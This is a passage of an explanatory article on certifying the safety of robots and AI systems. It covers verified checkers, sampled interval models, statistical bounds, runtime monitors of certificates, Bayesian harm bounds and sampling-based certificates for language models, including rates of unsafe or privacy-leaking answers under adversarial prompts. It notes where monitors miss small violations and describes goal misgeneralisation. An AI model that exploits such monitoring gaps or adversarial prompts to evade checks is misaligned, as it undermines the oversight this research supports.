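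Kohlen and colleagues suspect that the extra memory has nothing to do with verification, because an unverified program with outward rounding used almost the same amount.

With certificates, developers can improve the fast program without changing the checker, whereas changes to a verified program may require new proofs. But producing the exact algorithm's certificates and checking them with the verified checker takes roughly twice as long as producing them alone, and more problems exceed the time or memory limits. The checker has to read the entire model, and reading the files is currently its main bottleneck.

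Both projects concern models whose transition probabilities are known exactly. For the interval MDPs of the noisy corridor, the check for an upper bound would be the same but with the worst distribution within the intervals. Proof checking is less developed for neural network verifiers. Some can produce proofs that another program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each scheme is tied to a particular verifier.

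### What still has to be trusted

Even with a verified checker or a verified algorithm, the result depends on several things that the researchers did not prove:

- The kernel of the proof assistant has to be correct, and so do the compiler and the processor.
- Other software prepares the input. In the work by Chatterjee and colleagues, unverified code builds the model from a description and reads the files. In the program by Kohlen and colleagues, unverified code also merges the groups of states and converts fractions into rounded numbers.
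- The theorem has to say what its users think it says. Kohlen and colleagues prove that their program's bounds are correct, but not that rounding will let them get close together.
- The model still has to describe the real system. A checker can't notice that an engineer typed 0.0003 instead of 0.003 for the probability that a wheel slips.

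## Vision-based systems whose model is estimated from data

An engineer who enters the wrong probability for a slipping wheel can correct it by measurement, but nobody can write down the model for a robot that steers by camera. The robot's next move depends on where its vision network estimates it is, and that estimate depends on the light, the furniture and everything else in the picture. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model the vision network's estimates from samples and use ordinary equations for the rest of the system.

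In these systems, a network turns each observation into an estimate of the state, a controller chooses an action from the estimate, and known equations determine the next state. The surroundings affect this loop only through the observation, so the unknown part of the model is how often each estimate occurs in each true state.

### Counting estimates in 576 tiles

The first case study is a simulation without a camera. An agent starts at one corner of a 12-by-12 square and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting the barricades along the two far sides. It knows its own position, but its reading of the waypoint's position contains normally distributed noise, which simulates an imperfect vision system.

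Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles, placed the agent in each one and recorded 200 readings per tile. They sorted the readings into bins and used the count in each bin to calculate an interval for its true probability, called a Clopper-Pearson interval. For a bin that occurs in none of n samples, the upper end of this interval is

1 − (a/2)^(1/n),

where a is the permitted probability that the interval is wrong. With 200 samples and a = 5%, an unseen bin could have a true probability of up to 1.8%. The intervals go into an interval MDP, and an existing model checker computes the worst case. The model had about 16,000 transitions and took about 120 seconds to build.

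The certified chance of success was 69% from the starting corner and 84% from (7.5, 7.5), which is much nearer the waypoint. In simulation the agent succeeded in every run. As in the noisy corridor, much of the gap between the certified and simulated results comes from the tiles. In a separate comparison, the certified chance was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. The paper doesn't give the starting position for that comparison, and a different starting position may explain why 99.98% is so far above 69%.

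### A 5% chance with 99% confidence

The certified 69% holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Samples can mislead, so the figure comes with a confidence level.

Suppose the household robot completes 90 independent runs without a failure. Since 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099, the same calculation as for the 3,000 trials lets its developers say with 99% confidence that the chance of failure on a run is at most 5%. To allow for one failure and still make this claim, they need 130 runs. The 90 runs without a failure also support a bound of 2.5% at 90% confidence, or 7.4% at 99.9% confidence, so developers can get a tighter bound from the same data if they accept lower confidence.

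The probability that a certified robot is that safe need not be 99%, because it also depends on how many of the robots were safe to begin with. If every robot in a workshop fails 6% of the time, about one in 260 will pass the 90-run test, and every certificate the workshop issues will be false. The test still meets its guarantee, because it passes fewer than 1% of the robots that are too dangerous.

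Peper and colleagues report three numbers:

- The confidence in the abstraction, 1 − α, is how often the sampling procedure would produce intervals that contain the true system.
- The chance of safety, 1 − β, is the lowest probability of success for any system within the intervals.
- The conformance confidence, 1 − γ, is how strongly one should believe, after seeing new data, that the system in a new environment also lies within the intervals.

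Their guarantee for the original environment has one probability inside another:

P over datasets [ P over runs (success) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The product of the three numbers isn't the probability of anything, because α concerns repeated datasets, β concerns repeated runs of one system, and γ is a degree of belief about a fixed but unknown system. γ also depends on a prior, meaning what one assumed before seeing the new data.

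With more assumptions, one can combine two of them. If the developers accept the prior, and γ is the probability that any part of the new system lies outside the intervals, then the next run fails with probability at most β + γ, because the system either lies outside the intervals or lies inside them and fails with probability at most β. With β = 31% and γ = 30%, the bound is 61%.

### When the noise shifts

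To calculate the conformance confidence, Peper and colleagues recorded 1,000 new runs and again counted the readings in each tile. They updated a uniform prior with these counts and drew many random sets of probabilities from the posterior. A tile's confidence is the share of these sets that fall within its intervals, and the system's confidence is the median over all tiles.

In four datasets from the unchanged environment, the median was between 65% and 78%. The researchers then tested ten cases with a constant error of between 2.45 and 3 units added to the readings. The agent's success rate fell to 50.5% with the smallest error and 2.5% with the largest, and the median was zero in all ten cases. Any threshold between zero and 65% would have separated these cases from the unchanged datasets.

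This was an easy test. The researchers counted an environment as changed only if its measured success rate was clearly below the certified minimum of 58%. They left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't label them conclusively. A developer would need the most help with these moderate shifts.

The median is also weaker than what the theorem for new environments requires, which is that all tiles conform at once. If each of 576 tiles conformed with probability 70%, independently, the probability that all did would be practically zero. Peper and colleagues tie the theorem to their most conservative method, which takes the lowest confidence of any tile. Even that can be too high, because the probability that every tile conforms may be lower than the probability that the worst one does. The median is a useful warning signal, but it can't serve as the 1 − γ in the theorem.

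Wider intervals make it easier for a new environment to conform, but they also include more bad systems that the model checker must account for, which lowers the certified chance of safety.

### A car that steers by camera

The second case study uses images from Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and a second network chooses the throttle from this estimate and the car's exact speed. The researchers used 1,008 tiles with 100 pictures each. The model had about 23,000 transitions and took about 300 seconds to build.

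The reported chance of reaching the top within 200 steps is 99.91% from two starting states in which the car is already near the top and moving fast. By the benchmark's standard equations, the car would reach the top from either state within four steps even in full reverse, so these two results don't test the vision network. The benchmark normally starts with the car at rest in the valley, where the estimates matter far more. The test with shifted noise covered only the simulation without a camera.

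Parts of the construction also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm limits the probability of a wrong interval to α within each tile, but doesn't adjust for the number of tiles. With α = 5%, up to 50 of the 1,008 tiles could contain a wrong interval on average. Adjusting for the number of tiles would raise the upper limit for an unseen bin from 5.9% to 12.2%. As printed, the algorithm also calculates intervals only for bins that occurred, but an estimation error with a 1% chance of occurring has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 pictures.

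The program finds where the car can go from a tile by trying only the tile's corners, so it could miss a different action that a neural policy chooses in the middle. Peper and colleagues found that their model covered all the real runs they compared it with, but this test is not the proof that the theorem requires.

### Other statistical guarantees

Developers can also skip the finite model and use samples to bound the behaviour of the whole system or one part of it directly. The statement about 90 clean runs is a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound. "Approximately" refers to the 5% chance of failure, and "probably" to the 99% confidence.

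The scenario approach applies when engineers use the samples to choose a design. Suppose they want a safety margin that covers the camera's position error. They record 90 errors and set the margin to the largest. With 99% confidence, the next error then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. In general, if a convex optimisation program chooses d numbers so as to satisfy N sampled constraints, the chance ε and the confidence 1 − δ have to satisfy

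Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. A design with three adjustable numbers needs 165 samples for the same guarantee.

Conformal prediction can set an error margin from only 19 recorded errors by taking the largest. If the 19 errors and the next one could equally well have come in any order, the next one exceeds the margin with probability at most 5%, because it has a 1/20 chance of being the largest. This 5% combines the chance that an error exceeds a given margin with the confidence in that margin, and it requires no prior. It is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the engineers might have recorded, so the margin from their actual set may be worse. There is a probability of about 13.5% that more than 10% of future errors will exceed it.

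| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Effect of an unannounced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC bound | Test runs are independent and come from the same population as later runs | A limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | The limit still describes only the old population |
| Scenario approach | Sampled constraints are independent and come from the same population as later ones | A limit on how often a new case violates the design, with a stated confidence | New cases may violate the design at any rate |
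| Conformal prediction | Old and new cases could have come in any order | The next case falls within the margin with a stated probability, on average over calibration sets | New cases are no longer interchangeable with the old ones |
| Estimated interval MDP | Samples in each tile are independent, and the controller and equations are known | A minimum chance of success, with a stated confidence | The true probabilities may leave the intervals |

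If engineers recorded the camera's errors by day and those errors double at dusk, all of these guarantees can fail, and the original data will not show it. Robust versions protect against such a change only if somebody can bound its size in advance. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most η, a 5% bound becomes 5% + η. If it makes no event more than r times as likely, the bound becomes 5r%.

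The old samples alone are not enough to estimate either limit. If somebody moves the charger away from the red wall in every room, η is 1 and no finite r exists, because rooms like these never occurred before. The robust bound is then 100%, which is sound but gives no information.

### Monitoring a certificate in operation

A validation test on new runs can detect a change that happened before the developers collected the data. To detect later changes, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the certificate while the system operates. A supermartingale certificate's value has to fall only on average, so a single rise does not prove that the certificate is invalid. The monitor instead accumulates evidence by betting imaginary money that the value will rise.

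One of their examples is a robot that moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability ¾ and slips back by 0.01 with probability ¼. Its distance from the target falls by an average of 0.005 per step, as its certificate requires. The monitor assigns a score of −¼ to a forward step and +¾ to a slip, so the average score is zero. If the monitor always stakes half its money, a forward step multiplies the money by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375, so on average the amount stays the same.

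The money is then itself a supermartingale. If it starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the robot operates. If ice raises the probability of a slip to ½, the money typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the probability rises only to 30%, reaching 20 takes about 1,450 steps with the same stake and about 470 with the best fixed stake.

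Small changes were also hard to detect in the experiments. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, the certificate was violated throughout each run, yet each of their three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations.

Monitors need a different betting strategy when violations are confined to one region. In a model of a building that lost 8% of its heating, about a quarter of the observations violated the condition. A monitor that based its stakes on earlier scores from similar states detected this in all 50 runs, while the other two monitors never did. The researchers also changed the dynamics of systems with neural certificates trained by the method of Badings and colleagues. In those tests, the monitor that used similar states raised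 an alarm in 43% of runs, and the others in about 11%.

There is no comparable limit on missed violations in general, and Giacobbe and colleagues prove one only for violations that persist and have a known minimum size. If the average score is at least 0.1 and the monitor has all its money available, it needs about 4,800 observations to raise an alarm with 95% probability. For an average of 0.01, it needs a hundred times as many. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds, and no evidence about states that the system hasn't visited. The monitor also has to observe the true state, because if it relied on the same faulty camera as the controller, the error could hide the violation.

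*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes certificates that an agent updates as it collects data. In one example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the model was never trained on the forklift traffic there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until it has enough data. This is a position paper without experiments.

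### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

The methods so far treat the data as a sample from one environment. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start from a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true. They want to reject any action that could be too dangerous, without knowing which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members all explain the data equally well. A majority vote could overrule the one member who is right, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound, as with a credal set. When some theories are more plausible than others, the researchers rank them by their probability given the data. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories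 ranked above it.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest predicted harm on the list is then a valid bound at every step, even if the data are not independent. The proof uses the same inequality as the monitor's alarm, because the reciprocal of the true theory's weight is a supermartingale.

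Suppose three theories started with equal weight and now have the following weights:

| Theory | Weight given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 2.6%. For δ = 10%, α has to be below 3.3%, so theory C stays on the list and the bound is 40%. With α = 10%, C would drop out and the bound would fall to 2%, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

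Bengio and colleagues tested this safeguard on an agent that chooses among ten actions and triggers an explosion if its reward exceeds a threshold. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a guarantee with δ = 10% needs α below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost all actions, which prevented most explosions but also lost the agent most of its reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the results resembled those of a simpler rule that uses the weighted average.

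The theorem also requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight, and it covers only countably many theories, though the set of states can be uncountable. If the probability of a slip can be any real number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many theories, and a uniform prior gives each exact value a weight of zero. Restricting the probability to round numbers solves this, but the true value is then probably not one of them.

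The approach helps against goal misgeneralisation. "The owners want the robot at the charger" and "the owners want the robot at the red wall" fit the training data equally well, so neither loses weight relative to the other. A safeguard that keeps both can reject an action that is harmful under either. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when somebody records it. The drawback is excessive caution, since there may always be some simple theory under which a harmless action counts as harmful. They list this as an open problem, along with how much computation the weights require and the errors of any network that estimates them.

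### Certificates for language models

Language models are too large for the network verifiers described earlier, so researchers certify them mainly by sampling. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for declaring a distribution of prompts. A developer describes the possible situations as a graph, such as one linking related questions, and the program turns random parts of it into prompts. A judge labels each response, and a Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the probability that a response is acceptable.

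The vision-language model Qwen-VL was found to have at most a 10% probability of responding safely in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. For that result they also used BEAVER, a verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds for each prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) reports that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence with 300 prompts. Raising the confidence level to 99% lowered such figures by only one or two percentage points.

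Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study a single fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in how the model generates its answer. If harmful answers are rare, a sample may contain none, and the lower bound computed from it is then zero. They instead search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. This total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so the bound needs no confidence level. The search can use unreliable hints about where harmful answers lie, because a bad hint only loosens the bound. The bound can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

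Upper bounds on error are more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculate them in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* for models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They train and certify the judge on the same examples, which would normally make the error rate look too low because training could fit the examples by chance. Their bound corrects for this by adding a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned.

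Storing the changes to one judge more compactly cut their description from 576 bits to 80. If such a judge made no errors on 10,000 examples, the formula would bound its error rate at about 4.1% with the longer description and 0.7% with the shorter one, both at 95% confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) instead certifies when a model may answer multiple-choice questions without a human, by bounding the error rate among answers for which the model's confidence is above a threshold.

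The certificate for a judge applies only while the other model's weights, system prompt and method of choosing words stay the same, and users keep sending prompts from the same distribution. Lamb and colleagues write that a change to any of these requires a new calculation. The bound also measures errors against a set of labels, so any mistakes in the labels affect it.

Even when all these conditions hold, a certificate over a prompt distribution bounds only the average failure rate, as the 3,000 trials did. A user who finds a prompt that leads to a harmful answer can send it repeatedly.
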